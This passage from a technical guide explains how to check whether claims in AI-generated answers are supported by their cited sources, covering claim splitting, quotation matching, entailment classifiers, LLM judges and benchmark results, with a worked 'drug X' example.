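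The splitter can drop "only" just as easily. "Only patients under 65 benefited" includes the claim that older patients did not benefit, and finding no difference among older patients can't establish that. If the splitter returns "Patients under 65 benefited", it loses the claim about older patients.

Dropping a condition can also make a supported claim look unsupported. "The study saw no difference in patients over 65" is a fair report of the passage, but without "in patients over 65" it conflicts with the 20% result.

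In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases where a checker was right about a whole text but wrong after the text was split into claims. They found four kinds of splitting error: missing context, vague wording, too many fragments and changed meaning. Missing context includes lost causal, comparative and contrasting links between parts of a sentence.

FActScore's and VeriScore's splitters made different errors on a paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. FActScore's splitter returned "One factor is its performance in combat situations", omitting what it was a factor in. VeriScore's splitter left out the sentence about these factors.

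The splitting instructions in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) partly address the problem by requiring every name, number, date, place, qualifier and modifier to appear in at least one of the resulting claims. The splitter also may not add or drop information. A qualifier can still end up in only one claim when it applies to three, so *The Warrant Gap* also tests checking each small claim a second time with the full original claim as context. Another remedy is to state the link as a separate claim, such as "Drug X is the reason these patients went into hospital less often".

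Splitting too coarsely causes the opposite problem. If "Drug X cuts admissions by reducing inflammation" stays whole, a checker may find the fall in admissions in the passage and overlook that the passage doesn't give the mechanism. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its checker repeatedly accepted claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

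Some current instructions encourage claims that combine several assertions. The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) tells the model to list several objects in one fact if the same statement applies to all of them. This shortens the list of claims, but "Drug X protects the heart, kidneys and liver" would then be a single claim, even if the source covers only the heart.

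### Making each claim self-contained

"It works by reducing inflammation" means little without the sentence before it. Replacing "it" with "drug X" fixes this claim, but a name isn't always enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the answer is about the Swedish footballer of that name, a page about a different Ann Jansson could seem to support the claim.

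Adding too much context to a claim also causes trouble. If the rewritten claim includes Jansson's birth date and football club, the source has to support those too, and few pages about Jansson will. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose "molecular" facts, which add just enough context to identify the subject.

On 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, a checker that saw the claims without context gave the right verdict on the right person's page 68.7% of the time. Three ways of adding context raised this to between 73.4% and 76.2%. The checker remained poor at catching unsupported claims, where its score rose from 22.4% to at most 38.8%.

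A second experiment, on 812 claims, measured how often rewriting a claim added an unnecessary fact. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim that "Blackpink in Your Area" was a *compilation* album released in 2018. If the source has the date but not the word "compilation", the whole claim fails and the verdict doesn't show which part was wrong. This affected 9.6% of claims with a loosely worded rewriting prompt and 1.7% with a stricter one.

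Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't reliably judge whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. A tool might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a fact-checker who searched for it could find Smith opposing regulation of something else and mark it false. They test a claim by adding as much context as possible and checking whether the verdict changes.

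The source text is already fixed in a citation check, so the test is simpler. The checker judges the short and long versions of the claim against the same span. If the verdicts differ, the context missing from the short version mattered.

The added words should come from the answer or the user's question, never from the source. A splitter that reads the source may replace "people with diabetes" with "adults with type 2 diabetes", correcting the answer's error before anyone checks it. Adding words from the model's own memory is also risky, and Metropolitansky and Larson criticise Gunjal and Durrett's method for relying on it. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A checker can then use the added words to identify the subject without requiring the source to confirm them.

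Some sentences are ambiguous. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context doesn't show which meaning is intended, Claimify drops the sentence. It dropped at most 5.4% of sentences for this reason with any model tested. A citation checker should report these sentences instead, because users will still read them.

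Steps 3 and 4 can be done in either order. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared the claims produced by several arrangements with human-written claims, and got the best match by making the text self-contained first and then splitting it one sentence at a time. Splitting the whole answer at once worked less well.

The drug X answer has three sentences but yields four claims:

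1. Drug X cuts hospital admissions by 20% [in some group of patients].
2. The 20% cut [in hospital admissions] applies to people with diabetes.
3. Drug X works by reducing inflammation.
4. The study [of drug X] followed 2,400 adults for a year.

Claims 1 and 2 come from the same sentence. Claim 1 is about the size of the effect and whether the drug caused it, while claim 2 takes the effect as given and is only about who it applies to. Without the bracketed words, claim 1 would seem to cover everyone, which the answer doesn't say. Claim 4 could be split into the study's size and its length, but one phrase in the passage gives both, so splitting it would add little.

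### When splitting improves the verdict

Splitting makes each judgement simpler, but it also creates more chances for error. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the checker.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checking model of the same name, tested splitting claims into parts while keeping the source documents fixed. A claim counted as supported only if the document supported every part. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on smaller, specialised checkers, and made checking two to four times as expensive. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

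Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern across several datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the score of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of the stronger MiniCheck model from 80.0% to 71.1%.

The number of claims mattered too. On longer answers by ChatGPT, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% without splitting. It scored 67.3% with about five claims per answer and 57.9% with about nine. When a language model reviewed the nine-claim split for errors and revised it, the score rose to 67.0%.

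These losses probably overstate the risk for citation checking. Hu and colleagues ran a new search for every claim, so each extra claim could bring in irrelevant evidence. A citation check doesn't need those searches because the answer has already named the source.

Checking a claim still requires finding the right part of that source. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims into smaller ones improved the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect) by 0.06 on one dataset when each small claim had its own evidence. When the small claims all shared the evidence for the whole claim, the improvement disappeared, and on another dataset the score fell by 0.07.

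Developers can also train a splitter to suit a particular checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) does this by rewarding the splitter when the checker is more confident. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), a later system of this kind improved fact-checking by up to 6.24 points of F1 on a 100-point scale. A splitter with this reward could learn to leave out claims that are hard to check, so its extraction coverage needs a separate test.

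Most of these experiments test whether splitting improves a single verdict on the whole text. A citation check is also meant to show an editor what to fix. Even if splitting leaves accuracy unchanged, "the mechanism has no support" is more useful to the editor than "this sentence is partially supported".

### Judging whole sentences in context

Two systems from 2026 avoid splitting. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker one sentence at a time, along with the preceding sentences and the source document, so the checker can work out what a word like "it" refers to without a rewritten claim. On three datasets where sentences depend on their context, this improved F1 by more than 10 points over the best earlier method. On 14 datasets of single sentences, it scored 73.5, compared with 72.8 for earlier checkers of the same size.

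In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that people write and read in sentences, so small claims don't match what users see. Their system reads the whole answer and the whole source together. It then pairs each answer sentence with each source sentence and labels the pair +1 if the source sentence supports the answer sentence, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if it is irrelevant. An answer of 5 sentences and a source of 40 produce a grid of 200 labels, which shows a reader where to look in the source.

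The system is much better at finding contradictions than at finding support. Its F1 was 89.2 for contradictions, against 70.0 for a version that judged each pair of sentences separately. Its F1 for support was about 75.6, slightly below the 78.1 that two general-purpose language models reached after seeing a few examples. Annotators wrote nearly all of the contradictions for the test, since they found only 94 in the original material.

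Neither approach shows which part of a sentence claims more than the passage supports. In Chu and colleagues' grid, the passage's first sentence could get a +1 for "Drug X cuts hospital admissions by 20% in people with diabetes", because the scheme has no label for partial support. A reasonable compromise is to judge whole sentences first and split only those that don't clearly pass. This saves money, but a sentence with a small unsupported addition may pass the first check and never be split.

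### Pairing claims with citations

In the original drug X answer, every sentence has its own citation. If the model had instead put a single [1] at the end, it could apply only to the last sentence or to all three.

Zhang and colleagues use the narrow reading in their main results, where a citation covers only the nearest claim sentence before it. Onweller and colleagues use a wide one, where a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. Under the narrow rule, only the sentence about the study's size has a citation, and the cited passage supports it, so the answer looks accurate but poorly cited. Under the wide rule, the citation also covers the sentence about inflammation, which the cited passage doesn't support, so the answer looks fully cited but inaccurate.

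Zhang and colleagues measured how much the rule matters by letting each citation reach back over up to five claim sentences, but not past the previous citation. The share of claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, which tends to group its citations at the end, but only from 98.0% to 98.3% for Claude Opus 5.

The narrow rule suits a system whose instructions require a citation after every claim. The wide rule is fairer for ordinary prose, since people often put one reference at the end of a paragraph. But it can lead the checker to mark a citation as failing to support a sentence it was never meant to cover, so the checker should record which claims have a citation only under the wide rule.

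Markers in the middle of a sentence are more precise. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about cups, with one marker after "glass" and two after "plastic". Its software analyses the sentence's grammar to recover two claims, "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic", each with its own sources. When the researchers refined the claims to remove parsing errors, the support verdict changed for only 5 of 1,935 claims on one dataset and 32 of 3,923 on another.

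When all the citation markers come at the end of a sentence, each claim split from it should keep all of them. The checker should then read the cited sources together, because one may support the first claim and another the second.

### Choosing how much text to fetch

The citation determines the source, but the checker still has to decide how much of it to read.

| Span | Main advantage | Main risk |
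|---|---|---|
| Whole page | Contains definitions, conditions and exceptions | The evidence is hard to find, and the checker may not read that far |
| Passage | Usually includes the conditions near a finding | A reader still has to search for the relevant words |
| Sentence | Shows exactly where the evidence is | An exception in the next sentence is missing |
| Verbatim quotation | A reader can verify it without opening the source | It may stop before the population or the condition |

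Long spans are less reliable than they appear because software limits can cut them short. Onweller and colleagues cut each web page to 5,000 characters before testing whether it was relevant to the claim. Small entailment models often accept only a few hundred words. If the evidence comes after the cutoff, the checker will mark a supported claim as unsupported.

The drug X passage shows the weakness of single sentences:

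| Claim | Relevant words in the passage |
|---|---|
| 1. The 20% cut | "20% less likely to be admitted to hospital"; "may have contributed" |
| 2. Applies to people with diabetes | "adults with type 2 diabetes"; "No difference was seen in patients over 65" |
| 3. Reduces inflammation | None |
| 4. Size and length of the study | "2,400 adults"; "followed for a year" |

Claims 1 and 2 both need words from two different sentences.

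When a system displays quotations, it makes sense to judge each claim twice, once against the quotation alone and once against the passage around it. The first judgment shows whether readers can verify the claim from what is on their screen, and the second shows whether the cited source supports it. The two judgments often differ. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the support missing from the quotations was elsewhere in the sections the models had read.

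Web pages also change and disappear. If the checker can't read a page because of a paywall or a broken link, it should record a failure to fetch, not a lack of support. The safest course is to save a copy of each source when the system writes the answer.

### Matching quotations to the source

If a citation includes a quotation, the checker should first confirm that the words are in the source. This needs no language model, only a text search with clear rules. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of match:

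- **Exact:** the quotation appears in the cited section character for character.
- **Normalised:** it appears once the software has removed differences of formatting from both texts. The software ignores capital letters, treats curly and straight quotation marks as the same, does likewise for the various dashes, and reduces any run of spaces to one. It also strips out the source's own reference numbers, bullets and table markup.
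- **Elided:** the quotation contains an ellipsis, and the pieces on either side appear in the section in the same order. The software ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer pieces must remain.

The rule for elided quotations is the weakest, because an ellipsis can join words that don't belong together. For example, this invented quotation from the drug X passage would pass: "those who took drug X were 20% less likely to be admitted to hospital … in patients over 65". Both pieces are in the passage, in the right order and long enough, but together they reverse the finding for older patients. The rule on short pieces leaves another gap, because the software would ignore a "not" that a model inserted between two ellipses. A checker that accepts an elided quotation should therefore also read the omitted text.

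Accepting any quotation that is, say, 95% similar to the source would be a mistake, because changing "20%" to "80%" alters only one character.

### Checking against the original text

Some systems summarize the retrieved documents before the model reads them, to save time and money. The model then cites a summary, and a checker may test the answer against the same summary. If the summary contains an error or omits a condition, the answer will repeat the fault and still pass.

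Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared checking citations against summaries with checking them against the original documents, using 944 factual questions. A program wrote summaries averaging 8% of the length of the retrieved text, and a language model answered from them with citations. An automatic checker then scored the citations for precision, which is roughly the share that help to support their statement. Precision was 0.86 against the summaries and 0.12 against the original documents. The share of claims without support rose from 0.17 to 0.88.

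Part of this gap comes from the method. The summaries weren't linked to their source sentences, so Mody had to search for them. For each piece of a summary, the software took the ten source snippets with the most similar wording and kept each one that entailed the piece on its own. It found a match for only about 41% of the pieces. This search misses paraphrases and support spread over several sentences. The same entailment model chose the snippets and scored the citations, and nobody compared its results with human judgments.

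Precision was only 0.51 even when the model read the full documents without compression, so the low score of 0.12 should be compared with that figure. The gap between summary and source is still large, and it remained (0.78 and 0.13) when Mody repeated the test on 100 of the questions with a different entailment model.

Compression that selects whole sentences avoids the problem. Each sentence keeps a label for its place in the source, so the checker can find the original directly. In Mody's test, this method's precision was 0.49 against both the shortened text and the source. Developers who need summaries should store the source sentences behind each one. If a system hasn't stored them, the checker should read the full passages that went into the summary.

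A quotation can match word for word and still be wrong if the text it was checked against is a faulty transcription of the source. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe the figures and tables in their medical guidelines, and matched the quotations against that version. If GPT-4o misread a dose in a table, a model could quote the wrong dose and pass the exact-match test. For numbers that matter, the checker should look at the original table.

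## Judging whether the span entails the claim

Once the claims and their source spans are ready, the checker decides whether each span entails its claim. A person can do this, but a long answer can contain dozens of claims, so most systems use a program. These programs range from small classifiers that return a single number to large language models that write out their reasons.

### Entailment classifiers

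An entailment classifier is a language model trained on labeled pairs of texts. The usual labels are *entailment*, *contradiction* and *neutral*, which means neither. The classifier takes the span and the claim together as input and gives each label a probability. For the drug X passage and the claim about inflammation, it might return 0.06 for entailment, 0.03 for contradiction and 0.91 for neutral.

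The software then compares the entailment probability with a threshold, usually 0.5. Since 0.06 is below the threshold, the software flags the claim. A higher threshold catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones. According to *MiniCheck*, small changes in the threshold make little difference for most checkers because most of their scores are close to 0 or 1.

An entailment probability of 0.6 means that the classifier favors entailment, not that the span establishes 60% of the claim. The three usual labels don't include partial support, so partly supported claims mostly end up under "neutral".

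### Cutting long sources into chunks

Many small classifiers can't read a whole web page at once. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, faced this problem with a dataset that pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web articles they cite, which average about 120 sentences. They cut each article into chunks of whole sentences, with at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) in each. The classifier scored the claim against every chunk, and the software kept the highest score:

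score(claim, article) = the maximum, over all chunks, of P(entailment | chunk, claim)

The reasoning is that one chunk is enough to establish a claim, and irrelevant chunks shouldn't count against it. Chunks also work better than single sentences. With the same classifier, the F1 score on whole claims was 64.3 for chunks and 48.0 for sentences.

The rule fails when the support is spread over several chunks. Suppose one chunk of a report gives the date of a flood as 3 May, and another states that the bridge closed on the day of the flood. Neither chunk alone establishes the claim that the bridge closed on 3 May, so the scores might be 0.2 and 0.3. The checker takes the maximum, 0.3, and rejects a claim that the report supports. This situation is common. In Kamoi and colleagues' data, a fully or partly supported claim draws on about three source sentences on average.

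Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured the effect of splitting documents by giving a checker that can process long documents pieces of about 500 tokens instead. When the cuts separated wording that the claim shares with the document, more than 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. Fewer than 5% changed in the other direction.

The best-chunk rule can also accept a claim it should reject. If the software cuts the drug X passage after its first sentence, the exception for patients over 65 falls in a low-scoring chunk, which the rule ignores.

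Kamoi and colleagues also tried collecting the evidence first. A classifier scored each sentence of the article for relevance to the claim, and the software joined the seven highest-scoring sentences into one text for a single judgement. This gave an F1 of 72.9, slightly above the 72.1 of their best chunk classifier, but only when the relevance score took the surrounding text into account. When people chose the evidence sentences, F1 rose to 78.0. Human readers scored 83.3 on a sample of 50 claims, so roughly half of the gap between the software and human readers came from failing to find the right sentences.

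Large language models can now process far longer texts at once, so splitting texts into chunks is mostly a way to save money. A checker that has the cited passage and the passages around it should process them together.

### Training a classifier on missing sentences

A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, and real errors are expensive to collect. MiniCheck, a small model from 2024, was trained partly on synthetic examples. These came from two procedures, both of which remove a sentence that the claim needs for support.

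The first procedure starts from a claim that a person wrote and builds documents around it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts. Suppose one of them is "Ruiz is older than the mayor".
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination, such as "Ruiz was born in 1950" and "The mayor was born in 1962".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words, without drawing the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
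4. GPT-4 writes another version with one sentence left out. Without the mayor's year of birth, for example, a reader can't tell who is older. If a further check by GPT-4 confirms that the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts don't fill the gap, the new document becomes an unsupported example.

Documents produced this way can look artificial, so the second procedure starts from documents that people wrote. The software cuts each document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence, which becomes the claim. The software then deletes the part's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 checks whether the shortened text still supports every fact in the claim. If it doesn't, the shortened text and the claim become an unsupported example. The software also pairs each claim with the other two parts of the same document. Those parts cover the same subject,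 so they often support some of the claim's facts but not all.

In both procedures, the software also combines the facts into smaller claims, so the same claim can appear with a document that supports it and a nearly identical one that doesn't. A model can't separate such pairs by topic, so it has to learn to notice what is missing. However, neither procedure deliberately strengthens a claim's wording, so the training may offer little practice with errors such as a dropped "may".

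MiniCheck's developers combined about 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Their best model had 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model. It had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, and cost less than a four-hundredth as much.

Newer models outperform it. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes a 2024 successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which is about nine times as large and learned from examples written by a stronger model. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that even this version had trouble with claims that require combining several facts. They improved a small checker by training it on more synthetic examples of that kind. The checker from Yin and colleagues, which reads each sentence along with the ones before it, is a more recent model of similar size.

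### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training. It receives the claim, the span and a rubric (written instructions for reaching a verdict).

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) used a short rubric with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model may answer "supported" only if the evidence states or directly entails "every materially important part of the claim". The rubric lists grounds for rejection, including missing or contradicted information, a wrong number, date or name, too broad a scope, and an unsupported cause. The model must not use outside knowledge and must answer in one word.

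A one-word answer is enough to block a bad claim, but it doesn't show an editor what to fix. A rubric for editing should ask for the supporting words first, then for whatever they leave unsupported, and only then for the label. For example:

The judge assesses the claim using only the span and ordinary background knowledge that the intended reader has, and no other facts, even true ones. Words in square brackets identify what the claim is about and need no support. The judge first copies the exact words of the span that support the claim, or writes "none". The judge then lists everything in the claim that those words do not establish, checking who is covered, how certain the claim is, whether it asserts a cause, and every number, date and condition. After reading the rest of the span for limits or exceptions, the judge chooses one label. The label is *Contradicted* if the span and the claim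 cannot both be true, *Full* if the list is empty, *Partial* if the span establishes some of the claim, and *None* if it establishes nothing that the claim asserts.

The order of the label and the analysis matters because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, and each word depends on the words before it. If the label comes first, the analysis can't change it.

This format also lets software search the span for the words the judge copied and reject the verdict if they aren't there. The software can catch inconsistent answers too, such as a label of "full" beside a list of unsupported content.

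Worked examples also help. Seo and colleagues added nine to their prompt, and results improved for 11 of the 12 language models they tested. They suspect that instructions alone can't cover all the unusual cases. Vectara, a company that ranks language models by how often they add unsupported content, took a similar approach with FaithJudge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that this judge uses a collection of unsupported statements that people have marked. The most useful examples for a citation checker are borderline cases from its own subject, such as acceptable rounding or an inference that only a specialist would make.

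Some claims need a longer chain of reasoning. In *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025), a language model first sorts claims into those the source can settle directly and those that require inference. Two small classifiers check the direct ones. For the others, the language model writes a numbered list of premises and draws each conclusion from specified lines.

In one example, the claim is that SriLankan Airlines operates only Airbus aircraft, apart from a discontinued air-taxi service. The model's list shows that the source confirms the end of the air-taxi service but doesn't cover the rest of the fleet, so the claim fails. A reviewer who disagrees can see which line to dispute. Sorting claims into direct and inferential also raised the system's average balanced accuracy on five datasets to 74.6%, compared with 67.2% when it treated every claim as direct and 72.6% when it treated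 every claim as inferential. However, the premises can include "elementary knowledge" that nobody checks, which could let an unsupported fact into the argument.

### The four drug X claims

The rubric gives these results for the four claims from the drug X answer, with the whole passage as the span.

**Claim 1: Drug X cuts hospital admissions by 20% [in some group of patients].** The label is *partial*. The words "20% less likely to be admitted to hospital" establish the figure, but the passage presents the drug only as a possible cause of the difference. A smaller gap is that the passage gives a person's chance of being admitted, while the claim is about the number of admissions, and one person can have several.

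**Claim 2 is that the 20% cut [in hospital admissions] applies to people with diabetes.** The causal wording belongs to claim 1, so the judge should not penalise it again here. The span supports claim 2 only for "adults with type 2 diabetes", which leaves out children and people with type 1. Step 2 also requires the judge to read the rest of the span, which makes an exception for patients over 65. This exception doesn't contradict the claim, because the claim can be true of people with diabetes in general without being true of every age group. The judge should therefore label the claim *partial*.

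**Claim 3 is that Drug X works by reducing inflammation.** Nothing in the passage supports this, so the label is *none*. A judge trying to find support might copy "may have contributed", but those words are about hospital admissions and don't describe a mechanism.

**Claim 4: The study [of drug X] followed 2,400 adults for a year.** The supporting words are "2,400 adults" and "followed for a year". The passage doesn't use the word "study", but any reader would recognise that it describes one. Every part of the claim is supported, so the label is *full*.

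### Where word overlap misleads a classifier

A classifier that relies on shared wording can misclassify sentences like these. Godbole and Jia tested five checkers, including MiniCheck models and GPT-4 Turbo, and grouped the claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also occur in the source. For summaries and long answers, the checkers detected only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. They also labeled many supported claims as unsupported when the claims heavily paraphrased the source.

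The same measure can be applied by hand to three sentences about drug X:

| Claim | Word pairs also in the passage | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| No difference was seen in patients. | 5 of 5 | Contradicted |
| People with diabetes who took drug X were 20% less likely to be admitted to hospital. | 12 of 15 | Partial |
| The study followed 2,400 adults for a year. | 3 of 7 | Full |

Ranking the three claims by word overlap reverses their correct order. The first claim copies the passage word for word but stops before "over 65", which turns a finding about older patients into one about everyone. Over-reading often takes this form, because a model can change the meaning of a sentence by leaving out a word or two. A checker that passes the first claim and rejects the third is probably matching words.

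### Marking the words that lack support

A label of "partial" doesn't show the editor which part of the claim lacks support. Kamoi and colleagues therefore asked annotators to label each small claim as supported, partially supported or not supported, and to mark both the source sentences that support it and the words in the claim that have no support. In the partially supported claims, the annotators marked 25.2% of the tokens as unsupported, so about three-quarters of a typical partially supported claim had support.

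In one part of the dataset, 54.7% of the Wikipedia claims were partially supported before splitting. After splitting, only 18.2% of the smaller claims were, and the rest were either fully supported or not supported at all. Marking the unsupported words is useful for the smaller claims that are still partially supported. Kamoi and colleagues provided these marks as test data but didn't build a system to produce them.

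In the first drug X claim, an editor would mark "cuts". The second claim is harder to mark because it leaves out "adults", "type 2" and the age exception. The editor could mark "people with diabetes", but part of that phrase is correct. Marking works well for additions and changed numbers. When a model has dropped a hedge or a condition, the checker should also name the missing words, which is why the rubric requires a written list.

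### Judging several spans together

When a claim cites several sources, they may support it only in combination. MiniCheck takes the highest score across the documents, which assumes that a single document can establish any supported claim. In *CITECHECK*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked annotators whether the cited documents *together* fully support a statement.

One statement in a Chinese dataset says that an airline allows at most 50 kilograms per checked bag and 5 kilograms of hand luggage per passenger. Each limit comes from a different document, so a checker that judged each document separately and kept the best verdict would report only partial support.

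The simplest method is to put all the cited spans in one prompt, label each one, and have the judge name the span that each piece of supporting text comes from. The rubric should also allow the judge to list facts from different spans together, such as the two luggage limits, but not to supply a connection that neither source makes, such as the link between arsenic in a village well and the villagers' kidney disease. If the spans conflict, the judge should report the conflict instead of choosing the span that suits the claim.

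### A formal test of cited premises

Entailment is a matter of judgement in ordinary prose, but a program can test it exactly in a logic puzzle. Ansari and Liza (2026) did this in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* with P-FOLIO, a collection of puzzles that people solved in writing. At each step, the solver stated a conclusion and cited the premises or earlier steps it rested on.

A language model, o3-mini, translated each conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language in which every statement has an exact meaning. The dataset already included the premises in this form. The program Z3 then searched for a situation in which the cited premises were true and the conclusion was false, and passed the step if there was none. Ansari and Liza didn't count a pass if the premises contradicted each other, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion.

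In one puzzle, the premises are that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician and that he was a member of both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The conclusion is that some German politician belonged to both. This follows from the two premises together, but the writer cited only the second, which doesn't establish that Schmidt was German or a politician.

Z3 tested 1,305 steps against their cited premises, and 230 failed. Ansari and Liza then tested those 230 against all of the puzzle's original premises, and 191 passed. In most of the failures, the puzzle contained the necessary information, but the writer hadn't cited all of it.

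The other 39 still failed. Ansari and Liza traced 21 to faulty human reasoning, 11 to the translation and 7 to errors in the dataset's own formulas. In one reasoning error, the premise was that a song was not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it was neither.

A citation checker can use the same two-stage test. If a claim fails against its cited span, the checker can test it against everything the system retrieved. A claim that passes the second test needs a different citation, and one that fails needs new wording or a new source. Even if the claim passes the second test, the first verdict should stand, because a reader who follows the citation won't find the support.

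Missing citations will account for a different share of failures in AI answers, because Ansari and Liza kept only puzzles whose premises lead to the expected solution, whereas retrieved documents often lack what an answer asserts. Formal translation also introduces errors. The model produced no usable formula for 143 of the 1,514 original steps, and 4 of 50 translations the researchers checked by hand were unfaithful. A phrase such as "may have contributed" would be harder to translate than anything in a puzzle about parliaments.

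### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

LLM-AggreFact is the standard public benchmark for comparing checkers. MiniCheck's developers created it in 2024 from ten existing datasets and later added an eleventh. Each item has a claim, one or more source documents, and a human label of supported or unsupported. The claims come from summaries of news articles, interviews and meetings, from chatbot and search engine answers, and from Wikipedia. More than half of the test set's 29,320 claims come from one dataset, so the leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the eleven results.

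Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the leading results as of 15 November 2026, alongside those of their own system:

| System | Average of 11 datasets | News summaries (CNN) | Wikipedia (WiCE) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 60.6 |
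| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 60.2 |

The five systems below GauntletScore are *decision models*, a type of product that several companies released in 2026. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of possible answers and returns one of them with a probability. It doesn't generate text. In effect, it is an entailment classifier that also handles other yes-or-no questions.

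GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, breaks a claim into parts and runs each part through two decision models. Unless both models confidently classify the claim as supported by the source, it also uses a general-purpose language model. It counts evidence against a claim only if two of the models agree.

Its advantage is greatest on the CNN summaries, where each "claim" is a summary several sentences long that is often right except for one detail. In several cases, reading the summary sentence by sentence exposed an error that one of the system's models had missed when working alone. On WiCE the same strictness hurt, and the system rejected fair paraphrases and claims with trivial gaps.

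The scores at the top are too close to show which system is better. GauntletScore averages 79.51 and nimble-v4-max averages 79.45, a difference of 0.06 points. The CNN dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, so a different verdict on one of them would change the overall average by 0.08 points.

Scores have also risen slowly. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B already averaged 77.4 in 2024. The labels may be part of the reason. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 items from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. One ambiguous item required knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. After they corrected or removed these items, the scores of the nine checkers they compared rose by about 8 to 13 points, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth. Some of that rise was inevitable, since the researchers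 looked for errors among items where language models disagreed with the label. Even so, an average of 79.5 doesn't mean that a checker is wrong on one claim in five.

The benchmark's main limitation for detecting claims that overstate the cited passage is that it has only two labels, so a high score doesn't show that a checker can tell a claim with one exaggerated word from a claim with no support at all.

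### Cost, speed and explanation

In a test by do Rosario and Atef, the decision model Jev and GPT-6 Astra judged the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The models' balanced accuracy was almost equal, at 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, but Astra cost 187 times as much. They made different mistakes, and Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim verification.

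The table combines their prices with older figures for MiniCheck, which are based on its reported cost of 24 cents for about 13,000 claims, at 80 cents an hour for a graphics processor.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 claims | Speed | What the editor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (MiniCheck, 2024) | About $0.02 | About 12 claims a second on one processor | A score |
| Decision model (Jev) | $0.05 | One call, with no text to write | A label and a probability |
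| Language model, one-word answer (GPT-6 Astra) | $8.93 | One call, with a word or two to write | A label |
| Language model, full rubric | Roughly $14 | Slower, because it writes its analysis | Supporting words, unsupported content and a label |
| Several models together (GauntletScore) | No published price | Two or more calls for each claim | The stored answers behind the verdict |

The estimate for the full rubric assumes an extra 100 tokens of output at about $50 per million tokens, the price implied by Do Rosario and Atef's figures. Longer instructions would add a little more to the cost. Do Rosario and Atef didn't measure speed, and they told Astra to answer without explaining, so their results don't show how accurate it would be with a rubric that asks for evidence first.

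Using the expensive model for only some of the claims reduces costs. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest, about 30%, to Astra. The system cost $2.92 per thousand claims and matched Astra's accuracy within the margin of error. However, sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so Jev's confidence was a poor guide to which claims to send. The combined system also accepted more unsupported claims than Astra did alone.

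For over-reading, the explanation can matter more than the price. Running a full rubric on an answer with 30 claims costs about 40 cents, which is too much for a free search engine but very little for a medical summary that a doctor will review. A high-volume service could run a cheap classifier on every claim and save the full rubric for claims the classifier rejects and for subjects where a mistake could do harm. It should also run the rubric on a random sample of the claims that pass, because the classifier's most serious errors will be among them.

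## Testing the checker before trusting it

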